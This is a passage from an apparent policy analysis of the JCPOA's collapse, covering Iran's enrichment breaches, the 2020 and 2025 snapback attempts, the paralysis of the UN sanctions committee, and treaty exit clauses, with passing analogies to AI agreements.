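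INSTEX also left out the goods that mattered most. The E3 at first limited it to food, medicine and medical devices, which American sanctions did not target, so it never showed whether Europe could protect trade that Washington wanted to stop. Iran was selling 2.1 million fewer barrels of oil a day, which at $50 a barrel comes to about $38 billion a year in lost revenue. INSTEX's only sale was worth about seven minutes of that revenue.

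### Iran's breaches

Iran kept to the limits for a year after the withdrawal. On 8 May 2019, six days after the last oil exemptions ended, its government announced that it would stop observing the caps on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water. It gave the remaining participants 60 days to restore its oil sales and banking links, and threatened further steps if they did not.

The European parties could not make up for the US sanctions, and Iran continued to drop its commitments in stages about two months apart. It passed the stockpile limit at the start of July 2019 and began enriching to 4.5 percent a week later. In September it dropped the limits on centrifuge research, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. In January 2020 it said it would no longer accept any limit on the number of its centrifuges. The IAEA still had full access and could report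 each step as it happened. Iranian officials said they would reverse everything if the sanctions relief returned, which was plausible then because Iran had started with small steps.

Iran took larger steps after November 2020, when gunmen killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Western intelligence services regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work. Iran blamed Israel. Its parliament passed a law requiring more enrichment and less inspection unless sanctions were eased. In January 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent. On 23 February it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the JCPOA's extra monitoring, so inspectors lost access to centrifuge workshops and to their own cameras' recordings. In April, days after an explosion damaged the Natanz plant, Iran began enriching to 60 percent.

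The table gives the IAEA's figures from its report each May and for 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The JCPOA allowed Iran up to 202.8 kilograms of enriched uranium, none of it enriched above 3.67 percent.

| Date | Total enriched uranium (kg) | Highest level produced | Stock at 60 percent (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 123.9 | 3.67% | 0 |
| May 2019 | 174.1 | 3.67% | 0 |
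| May 2020 | 1,571.6 | 4.5% | 0 |
| May 2021 | 3,241 (estimate) | 60% | 2.4 |
| May 2022 | 3,809.3 | 60% | 43.1 |
| May 2023 | 4,744.5 | 60% | 114.1 |
| May 2024 | 6,201.3 | 60% | 142.1 |
| May 2025 | 9,247.6 | 60% | 408.6 |
| 13 June 2025 | 9,874.9 | 60% | 440.9 |

By June 2025, Iran's total stockpile of enriched uranium was almost 49 times the deal's limit, but the portion enriched to 60 percent mattered more. About 42 kilograms of that material is enough for one bomb by the IAEA's standard if enriched further, according to PBS News' *Iran increases its stockpile of uranium enriched to near weapons grade levels*. Iran had enough of it for ten bombs. Most of the enrichment work was also done, since turning this material into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes only about 60 separative work units. The 5,060 old centrifuges at Natanz could have done that in less than a week, compared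 with almost a year under the deal.

Inspectors also knew less after Iran removed the IAEA's JCPOA cameras in June 2022. According to Nonproarchive's (2025) summary of the IAEA's May 2025 report, the agency had by then lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production. If Iran had returned to the limits, inspectors could have counted the centrifuges it showed them but could not have established how many it had made.

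### Other explanations for the collapse

The order of events is good evidence that the American withdrawal broke the exchange. Iran complied for more than two years while it received sanctions relief and for one year after the United States left. It began breaching the deal when its last large legal oil sales ended. Dmitry Polyanskiy, a Russian diplomat at the UN, argued that Iran had tried every remedy for a year and then used its right under the deal to stop meeting its commitments (Polyanskiy (2025), in *Letter dated 11 August 2025*). But coming first does not make the withdrawal responsible for everything that followed.

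The deal's flaws help explain why the United States withdrew. Zak and Sabet (2021), in *From the Iran Nuclear Deal to a Middle East Zone*, point to the decision to negotiate without Iran's neighbours. Keeping the group small made agreement easier but left out American allies in the region, who arguably helped persuade Trump to leave. The sunset clauses and the lack of limits on missiles gave him further reasons. These flaws are not an alternative explanation for Iran's breaches, however. Its uranium limit was due to expire in 2031, but that was not why Iran exceeded it. A different flaw had a more direct effect, since the deal let the United States take back its whole contribution by presidential decision and gave nobody the means to replace it.

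Iran's own decisions explain much of the scale of its enrichment. When its trade disappeared, it could have stayed within the limits and kept Europe's sympathy, or held a somewhat larger stock of reactor-grade uranium as a protest. Its power station had no use for uranium enriched to 60 percent, and its research reactor in Tehran used 20 percent. Iran began enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, when President Biden had taken office and was trying to return to the deal. The E3 made this case in September 2023 in the German Federal Foreign Office's *JCPoA* (2023), accusing Iran of severe non-compliance since 2019 and saying it had twice refused opportunities to return to the deal.

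The later oil figures support them in part. According to EPRINC's *Iranian Petroleum Exports Under Shifting U.S. Sanctions Regimes*, Iran's exports recovered to roughly 2 million barrels a day, about 70 percent of their earlier peak. If lost revenue had been Iran's only motive, it should have slowed its programme as the revenue came back, but it sped up. Export volumes somewhat overstate what Iran regained, because American law also restricts how it can spend its oil money, and buyers of sanctioned oil usually demand a discount. Iran had also suffered an assassination and repeated sabotage, which the JCPOA did nothing to prevent. Even so, the loss of trade explains the small steps of 2019 much better than the large ones after 2021.

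Talks on reviving the deal began in Vienna in April 2021. By then both governments had more to undo than in 2018. The Trump administration had imposed sanctions on hundreds more Iranian companies and institutions, and it had listed Iran's central bank as a supporter of terrorism. The JCPOA left terrorism sanctions in place, but lifting the nuclear sanctions would help Iran little if the bank stayed on the list. Iran wanted these measures removed and asked for guarantees against another withdrawal. Iran, for its part, had learned to run advanced centrifuges, and no agreement could reverse that knowledge. Negotiators came close to a deal in March and August 2022 but failed both times.

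The JCPOA had an automatic procedure for restoring UN sanctions, which one determined government could complete in 65 days, but it had none for restoring sanctions relief. Reviving the deal required a new negotiation, in which either side could ask for more. The failure of those talks was therefore a separate cause of the deal's final collapse, though the withdrawal had made them necessary and more difficult.

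The strikes of June 2025 came too late to explain the breakdown. Israel attacked on 13 June and the United States joined on 22 June, six years after Iran first exceeded its stockpile limit. The bombing did make a deal harder to rebuild. Iran soon suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify where the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were.

The United States' withdrawal therefore ended the exchange of nuclear limits for trade within a year, but it does not fully explain Iran's stockpile in 2025. By then Iran had chosen to go far beyond what it needed for a protest, and both governments had missed the chance to restore the limits.

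### Whose performance the deal needed

A drafter can check for this weakness before signing by asking whether the other side would still receive most of what it was promised if one participant stopped performing and all the others carried on. This might be called a dependence test. The table applies it to the JCPOA, using the oil figures for May 2018. The judgments in the last column are estimates.

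| Participant that stops | What it contributed | Would the exchange survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | All the nuclear limits | No |
| United States | Suspension of the penalties on foreign banks and companies | No; most other trade stops too |
| EU and its members | Their own market, including about 21 percent of Iran's oil sales | Probably, in a weaker form |
| China | Its own market, including about 29 percent of Iran's oil sales | Probably, in a weaker form |
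| Russia | A destination for Iran's enriched uranium; nuclear cooperation | Probably; another country could take the uranium |

The deal had seven participating states but depended on only two, Iran and the United States. If China had stopped buying Iranian oil, Iran could have sold some of it elsewhere. When the United States left, Iran also lost oil sales to Europe, Japan and eventually India, although their governments had not wanted to stop buying. The EU had called normal trade an essential part of the JCPOA, but it had promised something it could not deliver without American consent.

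Seven more European governments joined INSTEX, but none could protect an exporter from the US Treasury, so adding more members would not have helped. Iran needed either a benefit that the United States could not take back or another route for its trade.

The test measures how much a withdrawal would destroy, but not how likely the withdrawal is or how the injured party will respond. Iran still had reasons to stay in the deal in May 2018, since UN sanctions remained lifted and the arms embargo was due to end in 2020. These benefits did not depend on American banks, and they may be part of why Iran waited. Dependence can also change. Chinese buyers gradually learned to pay for Iranian oil outside the dollar system, so an American withdrawal in 2024 would probably have harmed Iran less than the one in 2018 did.

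A substitute takes time to build, so it has to exist before any party leaves. Iran began breaching the deal 12 months after the United States announced its withdrawal, but INSTEX didn't make its first payment until almost 23 months after the announcement.

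## Using snapback: the attempts of 2020 and 2025 and their results

Governments have tried twice to restore UN sanctions on Iran through snapback. The United States tried in August 2020, two years after leaving the JCPOA, and almost every other member of the Security Council treated its notification as void. The E3 tried in August 2025, and the UN reinstated the sanctions a month later. Both attempts relied on the same paragraphs of Resolution 2231, which did not settle who decides whether a notification is valid.

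### The American attempt in 2020

The UN arms embargo on Iran was due to expire on 18 October 2020, and the United States first asked the Security Council to extend it. On 14 August, only the United States and the Dominican Republic voted for the US draft. Russia and China, both permanent members, voted against it, and the other eleven members, including all of the E3, abstained. The draft needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if Russia and China had not opposed it.

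Snapback offered a way round this result, because the United States could restore the embargo by blocking a resolution instead of passing one. On 20 August it notified the Council that Iran was in "significant non-performance" of the deal. An IAEA report from June supported this claim, finding that Iran held almost eight times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed, but the other members objected to the United States making the accusation.

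The next day, Kelly Craft, then the American ambassador to the UN, sent a legal argument, *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020). She argued that paragraph 10 of the resolution lists the United States by name among the "JCPOA participants", and that paragraph 11 lets any "participant State" notify the Council. According to Craft, the drafters had added the word "State" to keep the European Union from using the procedure, and could likewise have limited it to states "currently" participating. She also argued that only the Council can change a term it has defined. Her example was a resolution on Mali that defined "the Malian parties" as the government and two armed groups. No state could remove one of the three by declaring that circumstances had changed.

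Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members opposed the notification. Most of the Council relied on the ordinary meaning of "participant", and President Trump's memorandum of May 2018 had stated that the United States would no longer participate in the deal.

The underlying disagreement was about whether the JCPOA and the resolution were one instrument or two. Craft described the JCPOA as a non-binding political arrangement, which a state could leave without affecting its rights under a binding resolution. Russia, by contrast, treats them as one. In his 2025 legal note, Polyanskiy calls the deal an inseparable part of the resolution that endorsed it, which would mean that a state cannot drop its duties under the deal and keep its powers under the resolution.

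Craft had the stronger argument about the wording of paragraph 11, but her reading would let a state leave the deal, restore its own sanctions, and years later also take away the UN sanctions relief that the others were still providing. Iran, Russia and China probably did not mean to agree to that in 2015, so her opponents had the stronger argument about the paragraph's purpose. The drafters could have prevented the dispute by including the word "current" in the paragraph.

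The procedure then depended on the Council's president, who had to submit a draft resolution continuing the sanctions relief if no member did. Indonesia's ambassador, who held the presidency in August, said he was not in a position to take further action because the members did not agree. Niger, which followed in September, did not act either, so the Council never voted. On Craft's reading, the sanctions would still return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution, whether or not anyone had submitted one. The United States declared on 19 September that they had returned.

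Almost no other government agreed with the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wrote that he could not proceed because it was uncertain whether the United States had started the process. The UN therefore did not revive the old sanctions committee or its list of sanctioned people and companies. The arms embargo expired in October 2020, and the Biden administration reversed the American position in February 2021.

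Trump returned to office in January 2025 and did not repeat the 2020 attempt. In February he told his UN ambassador to "work with key allies to complete the snapback", which in practice left the notification to the Europeans.

### The European notification in 2025

The E3 were in a stronger position because they had never announced that they were leaving the deal. Their foreign ministers notified the Council on 28 August 2025. *Iran* (2025), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, sets out their grounds. Iran held more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the limit, and several hundred kilograms enriched to 60 percent were unaccounted for. Iran had also run thousands of advanced centrifuges, enriched uranium at plants where the deal forbade it, and cut back the IAEA's monitoring.

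The ministers had also offered to delay snapback and support a temporary extension of Resolution 2231, which would have kept their power to use snapback from expiring. In return, Iran had to give inspectors access to its nuclear sites again, account for its highly enriched uranium and resume negotiations with the United States. According to the ministers' letter, Iran had not engaged with the offer.

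The E3 wanted the 30 days to end before October, when Russia would take over the Council's presidency. In 2020, two presidents had helped discredit a notification by not acting on it, and Russia could have tried the same. It could not have kept the sanctions lifted by refusing to hold a vote, however, because they returned by default.

South Korea held the presidency in September and treated the notification as valid. It circulated a draft on 8 September, then delayed the vote while talks continued. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections, including at the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed in June. The agreement did not satisfy the E3 because it had no deadlines and nobody could have verified Iran's compliance before the 30 days ended. A call between the European and Iranian ministers on 17 September also failed.

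On 19 September the Council voted on whether the old sanctions should "remain terminated". The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia. Nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained.

Russia and China then proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, until 18 April 2026, with a possible further extension. The Council rejected this on 26 September by the same margin, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports. The E3 had also been willing to accept an extension, but the new draft required nothing specific of Iran. France's ambassador complained that Iran would not meet even the "minimal demand" of disclosing where its highly enriched uranium was. Sierra Leone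 and Slovenia, which had no part in the original deal, also wanted definite conditions. China's ambassador replied that the aim was only to gain time for diplomacy.

The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time on 28 September, which was the evening of 27 September in New York, so some governments date the return to the 27th and others to the 28th.

### The objections of Iran, Russia and China

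After the second vote, Russia's ambassador told the Council that there had been no snapback and never would be. Iran, Russia and China explained their position in a joint letter on 18 October, the day Resolution 2231 was originally due to end.

They argued first that the E3 had skipped the JCPOA's 35-day dispute process. The E3 had opened that process in January 2020 but soon suspended it. Polyanskiy maintains that the process never properly began, because the Joint Commission did not decide to start it. He adds that the text does not specify when the countdown begins, which days count or how a complaint moves from one stage to the next.

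Britain's ambassador answered that paragraph 11 of the resolution required only a notification from a participant that believed Iran's breach was significant. The United States had relied on much the same literal reading in 2020, but Britain opposed that year's attempt for a separate reason, which was that the United States had left the deal.

The gaps Polyanskiy describes are real, but he goes too far in requiring a decision by the Joint Commission. The JCPOA lets any one participant refer a dispute, and if the participants had to agree first, Iran could have blocked every complaint against itself. The E3's case is weaker on paragraph 37 of the JCPOA, which calls for the accuser to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the earlier steps. More than five years of intermittent negotiation may count as such efforts. Still, the E3 could have removed most of the doubt by filing a new complaint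 on 24 July 2025 and waiting the full 35 days.

The second objection was that the E3 had broken the deal themselves. Abbas Araghchi, by then Iran's foreign minister, wrote to the Council in July 2025 that the E3 had forfeited their status as participants. Polyanskiy lists as breaches their failure to lift sanctions as scheduled in October 2023 and the new sanctions they imposed a year later. He also cites a 1971 International Court of Justice opinion to argue that a state cannot claim rights under an agreement while failing to meet its obligations. France replied that Iran had chosen in 2019 to stop carrying out its commitments and had since exceeded every limit in the deal.

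Each side presented its own breach as a response to someone else's. The United States left in 2018, Iran exceeded its limits in 2019, and the Europeans cited Iran's conduct when they kept their sanctions in 2023. If only a fully compliant state could use snapback, none of the Western participants could have used it by 2025, however serious Iran's breaches were. But without that restriction, a state can break a deal and then punish the other side for reacting. The E3 in effect took a sensible middle position that is not in the resolution, holding that a state loses its rights if it declares its exit, but not over a disputed breach.

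Finally, Iran, Russia and China hold that Resolution 2231, and with it the Council's authority over the Iranian nuclear issue, expired on 18 October 2025. This depends entirely on the other two objections. The resolution and that authority expired on schedule if the E3's notification was invalid, but if it was valid, the old resolutions had already returned three weeks earlier, and they have no end date of their own.

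### A committee without a chair or experts

Before the sanctions returned, Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told RFE/RL (2025) that one test of success would be whether Western governments could recreate the panel of experts that had investigated breaches of the old sanctions. Security Council Report had warned that Russia and China might block the panel and delay the choice of a chair for the sanctions committee, and they did both.

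UN staff treated the sanctions as restored. They put the 1737 Committee's website and the sanctions list back online. Resolution 1737 created this committee of all fifteen Council members in 2006 to oversee the sanctions. Guterres also proposed experts for the panel, but the members never approved them, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

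The committee had no chair either. Council members must agree each year on who will lead all their committees, and in 2026 they could not, so the committees for other countries' sanctions also lacked permanent chairs. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) described this as the longest period without chairs since the Council began recording the allocation in 1979. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) traced the deadlock, which had lasted eight months by August, to the dispute over the Iran committee. The Council's monthly presidents acted as caretakers. In a letter of 30 July, the ten elected members complained that the impasse was damaging the Council's "credibility, effectiveness and institutional integrity" (Security Council Report, *August 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026).

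Russia and China also tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee at all. They lost the vote 11 to 2 in March, according to Dawn, and lost again by the same margin on 9 June. At the June meeting, the United States complained that Russia and China were blocking the report the committee must make every 90 days. Liberia proposed that UN staff report on the sanctions temporarily, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

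On 9 September, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for not complying with its inspection obligations. It was the first such referral in twenty years, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026). Western governments tried to use the referral to get the UN's Iran sanctions committee working, but Russia and China opposed them in the Council the next day (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026).

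The experts' panel also faced a deadline, as its mandate would lapse on 26 September 2026, although nobody had yet served on it. The committee had no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. On 17 September the United States asked the Council to renew the panel for a year. Eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the draft resolution.

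| Date | Question | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2020 | Extend the arms embargo | 2 | 2 | 11 | Rejected |
| 19 September 2025 | Continue sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Rejected; sanctions return |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend Resolution 2231 for six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Rejected |
| 9 June 2026 | Hold a meeting on the committee | 11 | 2 | 2 | Approved |
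| 17 September 2026 | Renew the experts' panel | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |

The last two votes had the same totals but opposite results because permanent members can veto a decision to renew a panel but not a procedural decision, such as whether to hold a meeting. Western governments could therefore keep discussing the sanctions but could not appoint anyone to investigate breaches.

### How the veto came back

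The drafters of snapback made sure that a veto could not block the return of sanctions, but they did not protect the staffing of the bodies that would enforce them. They ordered the old resolutions to apply as they had before, and one of these, Resolution 1929, had created a panel of experts for a limited term. The panel therefore returned with an expiry date, and extending its term required an ordinary resolution, which could be vetoed.

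| Task | What it required | Could Russia or China block it? | Position in late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring back the sanctions | No resolution to the contrary within 30 days | No | Done in 2025, but disputed |
| Restore the committee and its list | Action by UN staff | No | Done in 2025 |
| Choose the committee's chair | Agreement among Council members | Yes | No agreed chair |
| Appoint the experts | Approval by the committee's members | Yes | Never done |
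| Renew the experts' mandate | Nine votes and no veto | Yes | Vetoed |

The drafters could have set up these bodies the same way they set up the sanctions, by making the panel last as long as the sanctions, letting the secretary-general appoint its members unless the Council voted against them, and naming the monthly president as chair until the members chose another. Russia and China would then have needed a majority to stop the work, and they never had more than four votes in the table above. Russia and China might have refused such terms in 2015, though they had already accepted a procedure that took away their veto over the sanctions.

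After the veto, the United States said it would concentrate on finding a chair and updating the sanctions list, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Both steps depend on agreement with Russia and China too, so by 1 October the United States was also seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, as Massoud reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

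A recent model is the monitoring team that a group of governments set up after a Russian veto in March 2024 ended the UN panel on North Korea. Such a team can collect and publish evidence without Russian or Chinese consent. But its members have already taken a side, so governments that trade with Iran can dismiss its findings more easily than a UN panel's. An AI agreement would have the same problem if its inspectors lost their mandate and the complaining states had to replace them with their own intelligence services.

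### Did the sanctions return in law?

On balance, the 2025 attempt did restore the UN sanctions. A state that the resolution names as a participant gave notice, 30 days passed, and the Security Council adopted no resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. The strongest objection, that required steps were skipped, relies on a requirement in the JCPOA that the binding paragraph of the resolution does not repeat. The UN Secretariat considers the sanctions to have applied again since 27 September 2025, a conclusion it refused to reach after the American notification in 2020.

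No court has confirmed this, and neither text names one that could. The 11 votes for holding a meeting in June 2026 show how isolated Russia and China were, but a government can vote to discuss a committee without accepting every legal claim about it. Somalia voted against continuing the sanctions relief in 2025 but abstained in June 2026, referring to "divergent views" on the committee.

In practice, snapback required the Secretariat to decide that the 30 days had started, even though the process was supposed to be automatic. The secretary-general declined to decide in 2020, so the sanctions existed only in American statements. In 2025 his staff accepted the notification, which gave most governments an official list to apply.

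### Did states apply them?

The European Union restored the UN sanctions and its own suspended sanctions within two days of the 2025 snapback. Russia and China do not recognise the UN sanctions. Daniel Forti, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told Arab News that enough other states observe them to impose a "major economic cost" on Iran (*UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal as 'snapback' divide clouds path*, 2026).

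The clearest reported breaches involve weapons. Tammy Bruce, an American ambassador to the UN, accused Russia of acquiring short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and of supplying it with attack helicopters in January 2026, according to an editorial by Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster. The restored resolutions forbid both kinds of trade. The accusations come from one party to a war, and checking them would have been the panel's job. Another American diplomat, Jennifer Locetta, said that Russia and China wanted to suppress reports about their own activities, according to AP. That motive is a matter of opinion, but without the panel, nobody can reliably measure how widely states are ignoring the sanctions.

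The economic effect is also hard to isolate because the UN measures never banned most civilian trade, including Chinese purchases of Iranian oil, and American secondary sanctions had already driven away most other buyers. The restored UN sanctions mattered more for arms, missile technology and frozen assets, and for governments that want a UN mandate before they act.

### Did Iran change its conduct?

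Iran's conduct did not improve in the five months between the return of UN sanctions and the US and Israeli attack on 28 February 2026, when the effect of snapback would have been easiest to see. Within days of the sanctions' return, Iran said it would suspend cooperation with the IAEA, though the details were unclear, as Davenport reported in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). Inspectors still could not verify the stock of highly enriched uranium, which had been the E3's most urgent concern.

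The threat of snapback may have achieved more than its use. Iran signed the Cairo agreement during the 30-day period, then said it would suspend cooperation after the sanctions came back. But the agreement had no timetable, so Iran may have been trying only to delay the Europeans until their power to use snapback expired. Iranian officials had also warned that snapback could lead Iran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, their gravest threat, but in October 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described Iran as bound by the treaty.

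The war makes any later change almost impossible to attribute to snapback. Iran and the United States reached a ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum on ending the war in June, in which Iran promised to suspend enrichment. By then Iran had been bombed twice in a year, and wanting the UN sanctions lifted was at most one of its reasons. The war also did far more economic damage than the UN measures could have. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) cites an Iranian naval commander who said traffic through the Strait of Hormuz had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day, a drop of about 95 percent.

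The bombing also makes it hard to tell what Iran chose to do. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how the strikes affected Iran's enrichment programme. If Iran is enriching less, the reason may be damage to its plants. The British government nevertheless accused Iran in September of accelerating enrichment. Without inspectors at the sites, outsiders cannot settle the question.

Some states ignore the UN sanctions that the E3 restored through snapback. But if the E3 had done nothing, all the remaining UN measures would have ended on 18 October 2025, and Western governments would have needed Russian and Chinese consent to bring any of them back.

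### Lifting the sanctions again

The restored sanctions did give Western governments something to bargain with. Iran's deputy foreign minister said his country's top priority in the talks that followed the June memorandum was ending all UN and IAEA resolutions against it. The United States could quickly ease its own sanctions, and CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S* (2026) reports that the memorandum let Iran start exporting oil at once. But the United States could not lift the UN sanctions, because only the Security Council can.

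Before the E3 acted, Polyanskiy had raised the problem that Resolution 2231 contains no procedure for lifting the sanctions a second time, so they could last indefinitely. American officials answered in September 2025 that diplomacy could still remove them. That is true, but it would take a new resolution with nine votes and no veto. Russia and China could block new sanctions on Iran before snapback, but now France or Britain could veto the lifting of the old ones even if the United States and Iran made peace, although neither France nor Britain is a party to the US-Iran memorandum.

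Iran wants the Council to endorse any final agreement, partly because of how the JCPOA ended. Forti thinks this makes sense for everyone, since a resolution could lift the sanctions and give the agreement legal force. The resolution would need careful wording, because Russia and China would be voting to end measures that they say ended in 2025.

No such agreement existed in early December 2026. The interim arrangement between Iran and the United States collapsed in July, according to Reuters' *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026), and the 60-day period for negotiating a final deal ended on 17 August. Mediators carried messages between the two sides in New York in September, but neither announced a change in position. On 5 December, with the strait still closed and an American naval blockade in place, Araghchi said the June memorandum remained an "available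 basis" for talks.

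## Writing the terms of exit

The JCPOA contains no withdrawal clause or notice period, so the United States broke no rule about leaving when it left. The text describes each side's steps as "voluntary measures", and nobody signed it. In November 2015 the State Department told a member of Congress that the deal was a set of political commitments, not a treaty or an executive agreement. President Trump could therefore announce the US exit and carry it out on the same day by deciding to stop waiving sanctions. Foreign companies had time to wind down their business with Iran only because the US Treasury chose to allow it.

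In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen". President Obama had little choice but to use one, because a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if everyone is present. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting the deal, which left him at least 25 votes short.

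### Would a ratified treaty have held?

The United States has left three arms control treaties this century, all of which the Senate had approved. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The table compares these exits with those from the JCPOA and the Paris Agreement on climate change.

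| Agreement | How the United States joined | Formal notice | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Senate, 88 votes to 2 | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 |
| JCPOA | President's political commitment | None | 8 May 2018 |
| INF Treaty | Senate, 93 votes to 5 | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 |
| Paris Agreement, first exit | President's acceptance | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
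| Open Skies Treaty | Senate approval | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | President's acceptance | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |

No president asked the Senate before leaving. *Treaty Exit*, a teaching text, explains that international law does not settle who must decide, so each country's own law governs the question. Some countries' courts have given parliament a say. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) cites a South African ruling that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, after which the government revoked its notice of withdrawal. American courts have stayed out of the question. In 2019 Congress ordered the administration to give it 120 days' warning before leaving the Open Skies Treaty, but the administration gave notice of withdrawal the following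 May without first warning Congress as required. A 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but the Open Skies case is a reason to doubt that the law would stop a determined president.

If the JCPOA had been a treaty with the usual six months' notice, the withdrawal Trump announced on 8 May 2018 would have taken effect on 8 November. The Treasury's wind-down period for Iranian oil ended on 4 November, so companies would have gained four days. The United States would also have had a legal duty to keep its sanctions suspended until 8 November, which might have kept some buyers in the market longer. But many buyers actually left well before the wind-down period ended.

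A notice period may also bind a state less than its length suggests. When the United States gave notice under the INF Treaty, it suspended its own obligations at the same time, citing a Russian missile that it said violated the treaty. It tested a missile of the banned type 16 days after its withdrawal took effect.

The best argument for ratification is that it requires broad support at the start. The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years, whereas the United States stayed in the JCPOA for less than three. An agreement that could win 67 senators would have had Republican defenders in 2018, and leaving it would have been politically harder for Trump. That advantage comes more from the votes than from the legal form, so a president who lacks the votes cannot gain it by choosing a different form.

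### Iran's demand for a guarantee

When talks on reviving the JCPOA resumed in November 2021, Iran wanted a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under a future president. President Biden had already promised, in a statement with European leaders that October, that the United States would stay in full compliance as long as Iran did, but he could promise this only for his own time in office. Hossein Amirabdollahian, then Iran's foreign minister, suggested in February 2022 that Congress could at least declare its support for the agreement. That month, 33 Republican senators warned Biden that they would try to obstruct any deal he did not submit to Congress.

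Biden could not have met Iran's demand, because the American constitution does not let any government grant it. His successor could revoke a political commitment at once and leave a treaty after a notice period. Congress could pass a law to keep the sanctions suspended, but a later Congress could repeal it.

Negotiators reportedly discussed substitutes that did not depend on a future president's word. One would have let foreign companies keep working in Iran for a fixed period after another American exit. Iran also wanted to store its newer centrifuges under seal instead of destroying them, so that it could restart them quickly if the United States left. Both ideas resemble collateral. Stored centrifuges would not have prevented an American exit, but they would have given the United States more to lose by leaving. They would also have shortened Iran's breakout time, making the other parties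 less safe even if the deal held.

Iran's worry was reasonable. If the parties had revived the deal in August 2022, it would have had about 29 months before Trump returned to office.

### Why treaties have exits at all

The most common exit clause in arms control lets a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The state must describe the events and give notice, usually three or six months ahead. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, notes that these clauses leave the departing state to judge whether the events exist and are serious enough. Finke records that President George W. Bush justified leaving the ABM Treaty by the threat of missile attack from terrorists and "rogue" states. Russia could dispute that justification but had no way to appeal it.

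Laurence Helfer, a law professor at Duke University, describes an exit clause as a form of insurance. A government that cannot foresee how an agreement will turn out is more willing to join, and to promise more, if it can leave when things go badly. But members are also tempted to use the clause whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and those who fear that others will leave have less reason to invest in the agreement.

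A hypothetical example shows how much the insurance is worth. A state considers a five-year agreement that it thinks has an 80 percent chance of bringing it 10 units of benefit a year and a 20 percent chance of costing it 60 units a year. If it gives notice as soon as it discovers the bad outcome, then

expected value = 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 60 × years it must stay

| Exit terms | Expected value | Does the state join? |
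|---|---|---|
| No exit for five years | −20 | No |
| 12 months' notice | +28 | Yes |
| 4 months' notice | +36 | Yes |

Having some way out matters far more here than shortening the notice period from a year to four months. But neither notice period would help if the bad outcome were a sudden loss in the first few weeks.

States do use exit clauses. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period, 191 had lost at least one member. He also found that omitting an exit clause does not stop a determined state from leaving. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause. The UN Charter has none, but Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965. It returned the next year, and the organisation treated its departure as a temporary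 absence.

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found exit clauses in 60 percent of a random sample of 142 treaties, according to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*. Nearly all the human rights agreements had such clauses, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Where a clause required notice, the period was most often twelve or six months. Notice tended to be longer when members could gain by cheating while the others complied. Waiting periods, during which nobody may give notice, tended to be longer when governments feared that they or their partners would later be tempted to abandon the promise. The JCPOA had both problems but required neither notice nor a waiting period. A cap on training compute would have the same two problems.

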